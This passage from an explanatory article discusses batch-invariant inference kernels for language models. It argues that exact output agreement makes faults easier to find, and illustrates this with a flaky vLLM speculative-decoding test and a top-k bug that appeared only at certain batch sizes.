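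*LLM-42* adds that variety is often desirable, as in creative writing, and that forcing determinism on every request can be harmful. A server can largely avoid this problem by using a new seed for each answer and recording the seed in case someone needs to repeat the answer later.

The main reply to the first point is that exact agreement makes faults easier to find. When ordinary kernels give two different answers, developers have to work out whether rounding could explain the difference. Any difference between batch sizes is an error if the kernels are batch-invariant, so the test needs no tolerance. Thinking Machines makes this argument against developers who loosen the tolerance of a failing test on the grounds that models are random anyway.

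monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a case from vLLM. The test generates text in two ways, once with the model processing one token at a time and once with it checking four tokens at a time. With batch invariance on, the two texts should be identical. They sometimes differed on L4 GPUs but not on other hardware, which gave the developers a specific failure to investigate. In an ordinary setup, they could easily have dismissed the same difference as rounding.

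Such a test could also expose an error like the one in Anthropic's top-k operation, which failed only for certain batch sizes. It would miss a fault that affects every batch in the same way, so developers still need to compare the results with an independent implementation or a more precise reference.
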